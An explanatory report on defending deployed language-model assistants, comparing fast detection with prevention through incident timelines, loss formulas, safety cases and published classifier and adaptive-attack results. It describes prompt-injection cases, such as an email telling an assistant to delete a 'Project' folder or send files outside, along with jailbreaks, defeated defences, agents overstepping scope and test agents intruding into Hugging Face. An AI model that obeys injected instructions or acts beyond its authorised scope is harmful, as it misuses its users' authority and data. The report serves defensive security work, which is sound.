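# Detection Speed and Prevention in Security Operations for Deployed Language Models

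## Attacks on deployed language models and the stages of defence

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. With enough training, it can answer questions, summarise documents and write software. A deployed language model system includes a model that a company has put to use, along with the prompts, data sources, tools, filters and user accounts around it. Security operations is the work of monitoring such systems while they run and responding to attacks. Security teams can focus on blocking attacks or on detecting them quickly and limiting the damage, and most have to do less of one to do more of the other.

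### An assistant that reads email

Take an ordinary company assistant. Employees type requests into a chat window, and the assistant can search their mailboxes, open files on the shared drive and send messages. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, divide the working of such a system into eight steps, and a request like "find the supplier's last email about the contract and draft a reply" passes through all of them:

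1. The employee submits the request.
2. The client, which is the conventional software that coordinates everything, looks up which tools are available.
3. The client sends the model one combined prompt, with the company's standing instructions, the list of tools and the employee's words. The model may also draw on a document index or on memory from earlier sessions.
4. The model replies with a plan, here a mailbox search.
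5. The client runs the search and collects the results.
6. The client puts the text of the email into a new prompt.
7. The model writes its final answer.
8. The client shows the answer to the employee.

Longer tasks go round the middle steps many times.

Text from strangers enters at steps 3 and 5, through documents and tool results, and the employee may never see it. The model only proposes tool calls and the client carries them out, so ordinary code can check, refuse or log a request at every handover between them. The client can record the prompt, the identity and source of each retrieved document, the tool calls and their results. A company that records none of this will see very little, because a successful attack on a chatbot appears in network monitoring as another request that the server answered normally, as the Cloud Security Alliance points out.

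### Types of attack

A jailbreak is an input that a user uses to get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, an employee has jailbroken an assistant if they get working malware from it by presenting the request as a scene in a novel.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them against the interests of its user or operator. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an assistant searches an employee's mailbox and finds an email claiming that the last search failed and asking for the "Project" folder to be deleted to clear the cache. If the assistant deletes the folder, the sender has used the employee's authority without logging in. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it holds powers on behalf of one party and another party gets it to use them.

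Sources differ on whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of risks from a software security foundation, counts it as one. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about these systems, complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, separate the two but allow that they overlap. The distinction is useful to a security team because the two attacks require different responses. Suspending the account ends a jailbreak, since the account holder is the attacker. An injection works through a victim's account, so suspending it leaves the poisoned email in place for the next colleague whose assistant opens it. Direct prompt injection, OWASP's term for a user typing instructions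 that override the company's own, is closer to a jailbreak in this respect.

In account abuse, the holder of a valid account uses the system for something its rules forbid, without needing to trick it. For example, a salesman about to leave for a competitor might ask the assistant to summarise every customer contract he has permission to open. Each request looks normal, and the abuse is visible only across the series of requests. Requests made with stolen credentials may look just as normal, but they come from someone other than the account holder. An attacker who has tricked an employee into revealing a password might log in at night and ask the assistant where the company keeps its bank details, which is much faster than searching the shared drive by hand.

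The last type, in which an agent acts outside its authorised scope, may involve no attacker. An agent is a system in which the model plans and carries out a task over many steps with little human intervention. For example, an agent asked to remove duplicate files from one folder might go on to tidy three others. OWASP calls the underlying weakness excessive agency and attributes it to too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy.

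Public records give little evidence of how common each type is. Practitioners again ranked prompt injection first in the list that OWASP (2026) published in August, but it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop injection, so that fewer clear-cut cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but attacks that pass for normal traffic would also be missing from the database.

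### Prevention, detection, containment and patching

Prevention is any measure that stops an attack before it does harm. Some measures restrict what the model can do. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C passes on the rule that when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then lose access to the tools that delete and send. Other measures are guardrails, which are filters around the model that check inputs, outputs or tool calls and can block them.

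Detection is recognising that an attack is under way or has taken place. Containment stops an attack in progress, for example by suspending an account or switching off a tool. A patch stops the same technique from working again for any attacker. If a team stops an email-based attack by switching off the assistant's mail tool, it has contained the attack, but the same email will work again when the tool is switched back on because the team has not patched the vulnerability.

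These stages follow older incident response practice fairly closely. The standard guide from the US standards institute NIST has four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. In an abstract that NIST (2026) published for an event on AI incidents, a speaker keeps all four but argues that each needs rethinking when the target is a model or an agent. *AIR* (2026), a research framework, builds detection, containment, recovery and eradication into the agent's own working loop. Recovery repairs damage, for example by restoring the deleted folder, and can go on alongside the patch. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) centres its scheme on observability and the ability to contain, which correspond to noticing an attack and stopping it.

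The same software can serve more than one stage. A classifier is a model that scores text or activity as harmful or harmless. Suppose one reads each email before the assistant does and gives the "Project" email a score of 0.8 out of 1. If the company has set the classifier to block everything above 0.7, the assistant never sees the email, and the classifier serves as prevention. The same model serves as detection if the company has set it to raise an alert above 0.7 instead, because the assistant still reads the email and the alert joins a queue.

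If a blocking classifier wrongly flags a harmless email, an employee loses that email, while the same mistake by an alerting classifier wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time. A blocking classifier also slows every request because it has to finish before the assistant can go on, whereas an alerting one can run afterwards. Companies can combine the two by setting a high threshold for blocking and a lower one for alerts, and they can move a classifier from one role to the other as they come to trust it. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks*, describe the guardrails in Cisco's protection system as a "detection and blocking layer". They use shadow testing to validate new versions while the existing one stays in production, since an untested update might start blocking legitimate customers.

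### The timeline of an incident

A completed attack passes through six points. In the invented example below, an email contains an instruction for the assistant to send a folder of 200 documents to an outside address. The assistant sends the first document after 20 seconds and another every minute after that.

| Point | In the example | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Attack starts | The assistant opens the email | 10:00:00 |
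| First signal recorded | The log shows a request to send a file outside the company | 10:00:15 |
| Alert raised | Monitoring software flags the request | 10:05 |
| Person recognises an attack | An analyst reads the alert and the email | 10:30 |
| Attack contained | The analyst switches off the mail tool | 10:40 |
| Technique patched | The client refuses outside addresses that the employee has not approved | Three days later |

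Detection time, D, runs from the start of the attack until the defender recognises it, which takes 30 minutes in this example. Response time, R, runs from recognition to containment and takes another 10 minutes. Time to harm, T, runs from the start of the attack to the damage the defender wants to avoid, so it depends on what that damage is. If a single leaked document is a disaster, T is 20 seconds. If the company mainly fears losing the complete set, T is about three hours and twenty minutes. By 10:40 the assistant has sent 40 documents, which is a failure by the first standard and a partial success by the second. Whether fast detection can replace prevention depends on how D + R compares with T.

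D is made up of several delays with different causes. In the example, 25 of its 30 minutes fall between the alert and the analyst's recognition of it, so a shorter queue would have helped far more than a quicker classifier. Choosing the starting point also takes some judgement, because the email may have sat unopened for a week, and counting from its arrival would make D look far worse. Attackers also tend to need several tries. David C notes that failed tool calls can reveal an attack while the attacker is still refining it, in which case the first signal comes before anything has worked. Some attacks never reach the fourth point, so they have no D and are missing from any average of detection times.

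### What differs from ordinary software security

In conventional incident response, as Microsoft's security blog describes it, responders trace a path through the code, find the defect and patch it. They can show that the fix works because the same input always produced the same bad output. According to the blog, this approach fails for AI because a prompt that produces something harmful today may produce something else tomorrow. This makes it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. If an injected email succeeds one time in twenty, a team that makes an ineffective change and replays the email ten times will still see ten harmless runs about 60% of the time.

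There is often no faulty line of code to find. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old in which text typed into a web form reaches a database and runs as a command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never executes the text. A language model has no such separation, because the company's instructions, an employee's request and a stranger's email all reach it as one stretch of text to continue. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

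Zhang and colleagues go further and call formal guarantees for language models "fundamentally unattainable". That claim applies to the model but not to the code around it. If the mail tool accepts only colleagues' addresses, the assistant cannot email a file to a stranger, whatever it has read. Natanzi and Tang therefore prefer such fixed controls wherever a rule can be stated outside the model.

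Attackers also write in everyday language, so they need no programming skill. They can paraphrase any phrase on a blocklist in endless ways, which is why David C warns against filters that look for known bad wording. Swanda and colleagues nonetheless write text-matching rules as their first response to some new attacks, because retraining a classifier takes much longer. The two positions are compatible, because such a rule catches copies of an attack already in circulation and gives defenders time to retrain the classifier, though a patient attacker will reword the attack to evade it.

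The repair may be needed almost anywhere in the system. Natanzi and Tang list prompts, safety policies, retrieval filters, stored memories, model versions, tool permissions and data sources among the things a team may have to change, though many of these belong to someone else.

### Who holds which controls

The developer that trained the model, the cloud provider that runs it and the company that deploys it usually share control of the assistant. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, works through a case in which a prompt injection gets past a customer chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model's developer is responsible for how susceptible the model is to prompt injection and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud provider is responsible for the isolation between customers that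 limits how far the damage spreads. Whoever built the application, often the deploying company, is responsible for the guardrails and for the limits on what data the chatbot could reach. The deploying company also has to classify its data, decide what the chatbot may see and keep procedures ready for an incident.

The division of responsibility depends on what the company buys. For a finished product such as Copilot, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the full application stack, including plug-ins and safety systems. A company that builds its own assistant on Microsoft's AI platform shares responsibility for the model's design, tuning and integration. In its guidance on shared responsibility, Microsoft advises customers to start with finished products because these leave them the least to secure. Microsoft sells those products, but its point about having less to secure is fair.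 The drawback is that customers can see and change less, and CoSAI lists limited visibility into the model's behaviour among the risks of buying this way.

This division affects D and R. The model's developer can retrain the model and may notice the same jailbreak across many customers, but it cannot know that nobody in a customer's accounts department sends contracts out at midnight. The deploying company knows this and can cancel a stolen password within minutes, but it cannot retrain a model it rents. One organisation may therefore see the first sign of an attack while another has the means to contain it. CoSAI warns that triage, the sorting of alerts by whether they are real and how urgent they are, stalls when nobody has assigned owners for detection, containment and repair in advance.

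CoSAI recommends making exactly one party accountable for each component, except for the most autonomous agents, where the agent platform's provider and the application's developer share accountability for what the agent does. These agents act without waiting for approval, so a company that runs one should decide beforehand who is allowed to switch it off.

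## When fast detection can replace prevention

Fast detection can replace prevention only when the time to detect an attack (D) plus the time to contain it (R) is less than the time the attack needs to cause damage (T). Winn Schwartau, a security consultant, worked out a version of this condition for ordinary computer networks in the 1990s and called it time-based security.

### Time-based security

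Schwartau presented time-based security at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in a 1998 talk called *Introducing the Time Based Security model and applying military strategies*. A journal article, *Time-based security explained* (1998), and a book followed. In a short piece for Times Higher Education in 2000, he wrote that a network counts as secure if its protection lasts longer (P) than the defender needs to detect an attack (D) and react to it (R), or P > D + R.

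Schwartau was arguing against what he called "fortress mentality", the belief that high enough walls will keep attackers out. In an undated article for Cyber Defense Magazine, his example is a jewellery shop. One hammer blow breaks the window, so P is zero. The alarm detects the break within a second, and the robbers allow themselves two minutes before the police arrive. The shop is therefore exposed for 121 seconds, and the owner has to work out how much someone can steal in that time. For a network, he supposes that detection takes 10 seconds, notifying someone takes two minutes, that person needs five more to reach a computer, and the repair takes another two. That gives an attacker 9 minutes and 10 seconds.

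Schwartau advises assuming that a network's protection time is zero, because nobody can measure how long its defences will hold, and working on detection and reaction times instead. He also wants managers to agree in advance which reactions administrators may take, and under what conditions. He had seen companies come almost to a halt during an attack because they had no such policy.

P is close to T, but P ends when the defence gives way and T ends when the damage happens. Robbers who break a shop's window at once still need time to empty the display cases, so even a shop with no protection can save most of its stock. T is more useful for language models because a jailbreak may get past a model's training in one message, but the user may need fifty more answers to finish what they are doing.

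Schwartau concedes that the method needs separate calculations for secrecy, integrity and availability. This matters for an assistant with access to company files, because the company can restore a deleted folder from a backup but cannot recall a leaked contract. Schwartau's network example also leaves out insiders.

Critics mostly complained that the formula was hard to use. *book review.time based security* recommended the book to managers but found no practical method for applying it to a working network. The blog post *Where in the World is Winn Schwartau?* (2005) approved of the comparison with safes, which a testing laboratory rates by how long they resist a burglar. It said that the time an amateur needs to break into an unpatched machine is easy to determine, but the time a professional needs to break into one with no known weakness is much harder. It still considered estimates possible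 and worth making.

Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, searched a public database of 5,856 data breaches for real timings. Of the 1,795 breaches that involved hacking or malware, 150 had an exact discovery time, which averaged 198 days. Only five had an exact time for the theft of data, and four of those also had an exact discovery time. In all four, the data was stolen before anyone noticed the breach. In one, the theft took 2 days and discovery took 15. Farhang and Grossklags call this a very preliminary approximation and the available timing data insufficient. The evidence is thin and comes from conventional breaches up to 2016, but it suggests that real defenders often failed Schwartau's condition by a wide margin.

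### A yearly loss model

The condition D + R < T gives a yes or a no. A company that has to divide a budget needs to know how much it loses either way, and a simple formula for the expected yearly loss, L, helps with this:

L = A × p × (F + r × (D + R))

A is the number of attack campaigns in a year, and p is the share that get past prevention. F is the immediate harm from a successful attack, and r is the harm per hour until containment. Better prevention lowers p, and faster detection and response lower D + R.

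The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose a company faces 100 campaigns a year and 5% of them succeed. Each success does $1,000 of harm immediately and $500 more every hour until the company detects and contains it, which takes 48 hours. This might be the pattern when an attacker uses a chatbot to extract customer records one at a time. Each of the five successes costs $1,000 + $24,000, so the yearly loss is $125,000. Now suppose the immediate harm is $1,000,000, perhaps because the chatbot's first reply gives away a trade secret, and everything else stays the same.

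| | Slow leak (F = $1,000) | Immediate disaster (F = $1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | $125,000 | $5.12m |
| D + R cut from 48 hours to 4 | $15,000 | $5.01m |
| p halved from 5% to 2.5% | $62,500 | $2.56m |
| Both changes | $7,500 | $2.51m |

Faster response reduces losses much more than a better filter does for the slow leak, but it barely reduces them for the immediate disaster. With these numbers, the two improvements are worth the same when F is $20,000, or forty times the hourly harm. If both cost the same, the company should choose the faster response when F is below that figure and the better filter when F is above it. Faster response cannot reduce the loss below A × p × F, which is $5,000 a year for the slow leak and $5m for the immediate disaster.

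Each improvement also makes the other less valuable. Against the slow leak, halving p saves $62,500 a year at the start, but only $7,500 once the company has cut its response time to four hours.

Stricter blocking also stops more harmless requests. Suppose the company handles 10 million harmless requests a year and loses $1 for each one it wrongly blocks. If the false positive rate rises by 0.625 percentage points, the company wrongly blocks 62,500 more requests, which cancels the $62,500 gained by halving p. For a company that already responds in four hours, a rise of 0.075 points cancels the gain. In the case of the immediate disaster, the rate would have to rise by more than 25 points to cancel the gain, so a company facing that kind of harm can accept many more false positives.

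Detection also costs money, and the formula leaves out expenses such as analysts' salaries and computing power for monitoring software. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives some idea of the cost at a large developer. OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. A smaller company will have very different costs, but it should still subtract them from the savings in the table before choosing.

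### Limits of the loss model

The formula adds the same harm every hour, which is often wrong. The assistant that leaked a folder of 200 documents, for example, would have sent them all in under three and a half hours, so cutting D + R from 48 hours to 4 would not have prevented any of the leak. A team should estimate T before spending money to reduce D + R, since a reduction that still leaves D + R above T may prevent very little harm.

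Harm can also accelerate. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, other people copy it, and suspending the first account does not stop them. In ordinary software, attacks on a vulnerability increase by up to 100,000 times after its public disclosure, according to research quoted in Schneier on Security's *Studying Zero-Day Attacks* (2012). Suppose r, the hourly harm, starts at $500 and doubles every 12 hours as a technique spreads. The total harm over 48 hours is then about $130,000, compared with $24,000 at a constant rate. Over four hours, it is $2,250, compared with $2,000. A fast response therefore prevents far more harm when a technique spreads, but it has to include a patch, which may take days longer than suspending an account.

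The formula also requires a detection time for every successful attack, but some attacks go unnoticed. An intrusion that ran for 198 days, the average in Farhang and Grossklags' data, would cost about $2.4m at $500 an hour if the attacker kept finding things worth taking. That is nineteen times the yearly loss in the slow-leak example, so a single missed attack may account for most of a team's losses even if the team catches most attacks within four hours.

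Prevention and detection also affect each other, although the formula treats them as separate. Blocked attempts slow an attacker down, which lengthens T, and they leave records that can shorten D. Suppose a filter stops half of an attacker's requests at random and the attacker needs ten answers. The chance of getting all ten without a block is about one in a thousand. If the attacker keeps trying, they will need about twenty requests and run into about ten blocks. If each block has a one-in-five chance of leading an analyst to the account, ten blocks will expose the attacker about 89% of the time. So a filter that lets half of all harmful requests through can still be valuable if someone reads its logs.

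*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of filters that guard a model against dangerous requests, similarly estimates that imperfect safeguards could reduce the model's help to an attacker by several orders of magnitude if the attacker's project has many steps. The estimate depends on the steps being independent and equally difficult. A universal jailbreak, a technique that works on almost any request, removes that independence because an attacker who gets one answer can get the rest in the same way.

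### Arguments for speed, prevention and both

Swanda and colleagues at Cisco call rapid response "the only practical solution" to novel attacks. They say classifiers often misjudge attacks unlike those in their training data. Attacks are rare among ordinary requests, so a company has to set its classifier to raise very few false alarms, which lets more attacks through. Each retrained version also needs a slow and careful release. Because no filter can stop every attack, they argue, defenders should aim to block each new technique before it spreads to a large share of customers.

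This is a good argument for protecting every customer after the first, but it does little for the first. Cisco also sells this kind of protection. The argument is about filters, which are just one form of prevention, so the word "only" is too strong.

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, offer some theoretical support for relying on response. They modelled an attacker who knows the defender's whole strategy and need not act rationally. A defender who learns from past attacks, without overreacting to the latest one, can keep losses within a bounded ratio of those under the best fixed defence. This result is more useful to a company that suffers many small attacks than to one that the first attack could ruin, because a defender has to survive an attack to learn from it.

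Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, set much the same limit. Although they developed methods for patching against a jailbreak after seeing only a few examples, they warn that rapid response may be inadequate where a single output can directly cause substantial harm. Their experiments assume that the defender can recognise a harmful answer only after the user has received it, so in the loss model the company always incurs F.

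They expect rapid response to work better when an attacker needs a long series of exchanges with the jailbroken model. It also helps if people first try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting the model to swear, because this warns the defender before anyone uses it for something dangerous. Finally, it helps if most people who discover jailbreaks mean well and use methods similar to attackers'. Developers can encourage this by paying for reports, but they have much less control over how quickly a given misuse does harm.

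Other security specialists prefer designs that restrict what a model can do after a prompt injection. They argue that a filter that usually works does not provide security, because an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Repeated attempts do not weaken a rule enforced in ordinary code in this way. David C's rule about lowering a model's privileges and a mail tool that refuses outside addresses both follow this approach.

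In the loss model, such restrictions mainly reduce F. Suppose the company facing the immediate disaster limits its assistant to one project folder, which cuts the harm done at once from $1,000,000 to $10,000. With the same filter and 48-hour response, the yearly loss falls from $5.12m to $170,000. Neither change in the table reduced the loss nearly as much. However, the assistant becomes less useful because it can no longer answer questions about anything outside that folder.

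Restricting a model's permissions works particularly well against prompt injection, because the harm usually passes through a tool or data source that the company controls. It does less against jailbreaks, where the answer itself may be the harm and the company has no permission to remove. This difference probably explains some of the disagreement between Cisco's researchers and the advocates of restriction. A company that runs an email assistant can rely heavily on restriction, while a developer that offers a general chatbot to the public has to depend more on filters and response.

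In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on an intrusion into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by agents OpenAI was testing. It recommends using several overlapping, independent controls at each of the prevention, detection and mitigation stages. OpenAI warns that groups of agents can search a defence for mistakes thoroughly and at machine speed, so a single misconfiguration may be enough to let them in. If the controls are independent, the agents have to defeat all of them. OpenAI also wants companies to keep attacking their own systems with AI agents, because ordinary software changes can open new gaps without anyone noticing.

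This argument depends on the controls failing independently. Three controls that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss one in a thousand if their failures are independent. But if one administrator's password can switch off all three, an attacker who steals it can get past them as easily as past one. Companies often run their filters, logs and alerts on the same platform, so they may have fewer independent controls than they think.

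OpenAI also limits part of its response time. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, it halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is close to Schwartau's advice that managers decide in advance how to react. The limit prevents a flagged process from running all weekend because an overloaded team has not reviewed the alert, but it does not shorten the time before the alert.

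### Response time in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer and includes response time in the estimate of risk. The developer's assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm, and the developer must show that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a chosen threshold.

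The developer begins by paying a red team, people who try to get past the safeguards. The developer records how many harmful requests each member gets answered and how many hours this takes. When the system would have banned a member's account, the developer adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new one. The result is a measure of protection in units of time, which Schwartau thought nobody could obtain for a network. This measure still depends on the red team being at least as good as the attackers.

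The next step turns these hours into an amount of harm. With slightly changed symbols, the expected yearly harm is

a × H × ∫ s(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts in a year and H is the damage from a successful one. The chance of success after t days of effort is s(t), and f(t) describes how many days people are willing to spend. Safeguards change s(t) by adding time. Suppose that a novice needs 10 days of work with an unprotected assistant, and that getting past the safeguards takes another 20. After 30 days, the novice has the same chance of success that they would otherwise have had after 10, and many people will have given up by then. The developer subtracts the harm that would occur without the assistant, and the remainder is the risk that the assistant adds.

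Safeguards can fail after release, so Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden failure, in which novices begin their attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless on a chosen day. The risk rises gradually because people still need time to finish their projects. With the example settings, it crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. The argument holds because the developer has promised to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, by repairing the safeguards or, if that fails, by restricting access to the assistant. This applies Schwartau's condition to the total risk from many users instead of a single break-in.

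Neither number describes a real system. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary and describe the risk model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. It is also somewhat unclear when the month starts. In the main argument, it starts when the developer identifies the rising risk, while the three months start when the jailbreak appears. If a jailbreak circulated privately for ten weeks before the developer heard of it, a month-long repair would come too late. To try to keep this delay short, they have the red team keep working after release and let it search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets.

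A weaker assumption is that releasing the jailbreak does not change how often people attempt misuse. According to figures in Schneier on Security, attacks on ordinary software can multiply after a public disclosure. Misuse that takes weeks of effort will probably spread more slowly than an automated attack on a web server, but even a modest rise in attempts would lower the threshold below three months.

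The argument also works only if the harm takes a long time to cause. Clymer and colleagues count only attempts that last more than two weeks, and they acknowledge that a one-month response would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days. They leave such cases as an open question. A developer facing one would have to rely on safeguards that hold from the start, or withhold the dangerous capability.

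## How well attacks can be blocked, and at what cost

Refusal training and classifiers can only make an attack less likely to succeed. Rules in ordinary code can guarantee that the system won't take certain actions, whatever the model has read, but they protect only against those actions and usually make the system less useful.

### Refusal training

Developers train a model to refuse by giving it many examples of harmful requests and rewarding it for declining them. This stops most people who simply ask, and it needs no extra software because the model itself does the refusing. Training makes refusal more likely across many wordings but does not guarantee it, and nobody can test every wording.

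Coverage is also uneven. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of leading models by attacking them. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably safer, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance to attack. Refusal training protects open-weight models least, because anyone can download them, cheaply remove the refusals and run them on their own computer.

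Developers have used similar training against prompt injection, and they usually test it on a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. They used software that generates attacks and revises them based on the system's responses. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

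Resistance to fixed attacks evidently did not carry over to adaptive ones. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant handles tasks such as messaging and travel booking. Fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and adaptive attacks 96%. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against jailbreaks, failed in every case. Two simpler defences use the prompt to remind the model whose instructions to follow. Adaptive attacks raised the success rates against them from as low as 1% to more than 95%.

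Models differ in how well they resist attack without added defences. The adaptive software succeeded in every test case against Gemini 2.5 Pro, usually within about 13 attempts. Against GPT-5 Mini it succeeded in 75% of cases, and a typical success took 58 attempts. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would close most of this gap.

### Classifiers that block

A classifier outside the model gives the attacker a second obstacle. Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its constitutional classifiers, which guard its Claude models. The developer writes a "constitution" that describes which content to allow and which to forbid, uses it to generate many artificial examples, and trains the classifiers on them. In the first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the answer while the model is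 still writing it. To cover a new threat, the developer can change the constitution and generate new examples.

That version refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic's researchers later found attacks that got past it because each classifier processed only half of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the question.

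The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run, so the system uses a lighter check first. In the final version, this check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the model already calculates as it writes. For one mid-sized open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, and the system combines their scores.

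Participants in a bounty programme tested each version by trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost relative to older pair |
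|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The four attacks that fully defeated the older pair took an average of 27 hours each to find. The one attack that fully defeated the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and the only high-risk vulnerability they found took 30 hours.

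The evidence that the new system is cheaper to run is stronger than the evidence that it is safer. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If attempts are independent, one or none would turn up by chance about 12% of the time at that rate. Anthropic also changed the questions and prizes between rounds. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The classifiers cover only these weapons, so they don't block a request for a phishing email.

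The new system's 3.5% cost figure is a share of what the older classifiers cost. If those still add about 23% to the cost of running the model, the new system adds about 0.8%. A newer build of the older pair of classifiers had already cut the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.073%, so most of the drop in refusals came before the redesign.

Classifiers that look for prompt injection did much worse in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. These are their results on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant:

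| Defence | Tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard blocked the most attacks, but it also nearly halved the share of tasks the assistant completed, which few companies would accept. The median leaves out searches that had still failed after 800 attempts, so it somewhat understates the effort. The attacking software also had access to each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker often does not.

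The two sets of results are not directly comparable, but the subject matter probably explains part of the difference. A detailed question about nerve agents is fairly easy to recognise, and few people have an innocent reason to ask it, whereas an injected instruction can look like ordinary office procedure. Many of the successful injections were not obviously harmful, and the detectors could not have caught them without flagging many more harmless messages. AISI likewise suggests that misuse is easier to block when the requests involved have few legitimate uses.

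A block rate for a single known attack, like any result on a fixed test, does not show how well a defense would handle an attacker who changes the attack. According to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses*, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch. The US government responded with export controls, which led to a temporary worldwide shutdown of the model. Anthropic brought the model back with an updated classifier, which it said blocked that jailbreak more than 99% of the time.

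### The blocking threshold and the cost of over-refusal

Lowering a classifier's blocking threshold stops more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests. In this invented example, an assistant receives 1,000 attacks and a million harmless requests in a month:

| Block above | Attacks missed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 10,000 |
| 0.7 | 150 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 100 |

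Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 blocks 100 more attacks but also 9,000 more harmless requests. This is worthwhile if a missed attack costs the company more than 90 times as much as a wrongful refusal. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 lets through 900 more harmless requests but also 250 more attacks, which is worthwhile only if a missed attack costs less than 3.6 times as much as a wrongful refusal. For any ratio in between, 0.7 is the best of the three thresholds.

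The table's figures also hold only if attackers do not react. An attacker who notices a block can reword the request, so the company will miss more attacks than it expects at every threshold.

A two-stage system makes the choice easier because a false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal. Anthropic could therefore set its probe to flag over 100 times as much traffic as the whole system refuses.

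Even low refusal rates add up over 10 million requests, where a rate of 0.38% means 38,000 refusals and a rate of 0.05% means 5,000. Some of these requests are real attacks, so the number of wrongful refusals is lower. Wrongful refusals probably fall mostly on a few groups of users. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The average rate doesn't show this unevenness, and a chemistry teacher may run into refusals every week while most users never see one.

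Blocking can also delay answers. Anthropic's exchange classifier checks an answer in batches as the model writes it, so the user does not have to wait for the full answer to be checked. However, part of a harmful answer may appear before the classifier stops it. MELON, another defence tested by Nasr and colleagues, runs the model a second time without the user's real request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. This requires extra computing for every task, and adaptive attacks still succeeded against it 89% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

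### Limits on tools and data

Jailbreaking a chatbot without tools produces only text. Natanzi and Tang point out that in an agent, the same jailbreak can become a command to read, write, send or run something. The controls they list include least privilege (giving the assistant only the permissions its task needs) and sandboxing (running it in an isolated environment).

Limits on an assistant's permissions can guarantee that some attacks fail. If the assistant's account can read the shared drive but cannot change it, no email can make the assistant delete a folder there.

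The guarantee does not cover actions the assistant is still allowed to take. An assistant with read-only access can give an employee a false summary, or put confidential salaries into a draft that the employee then sends.

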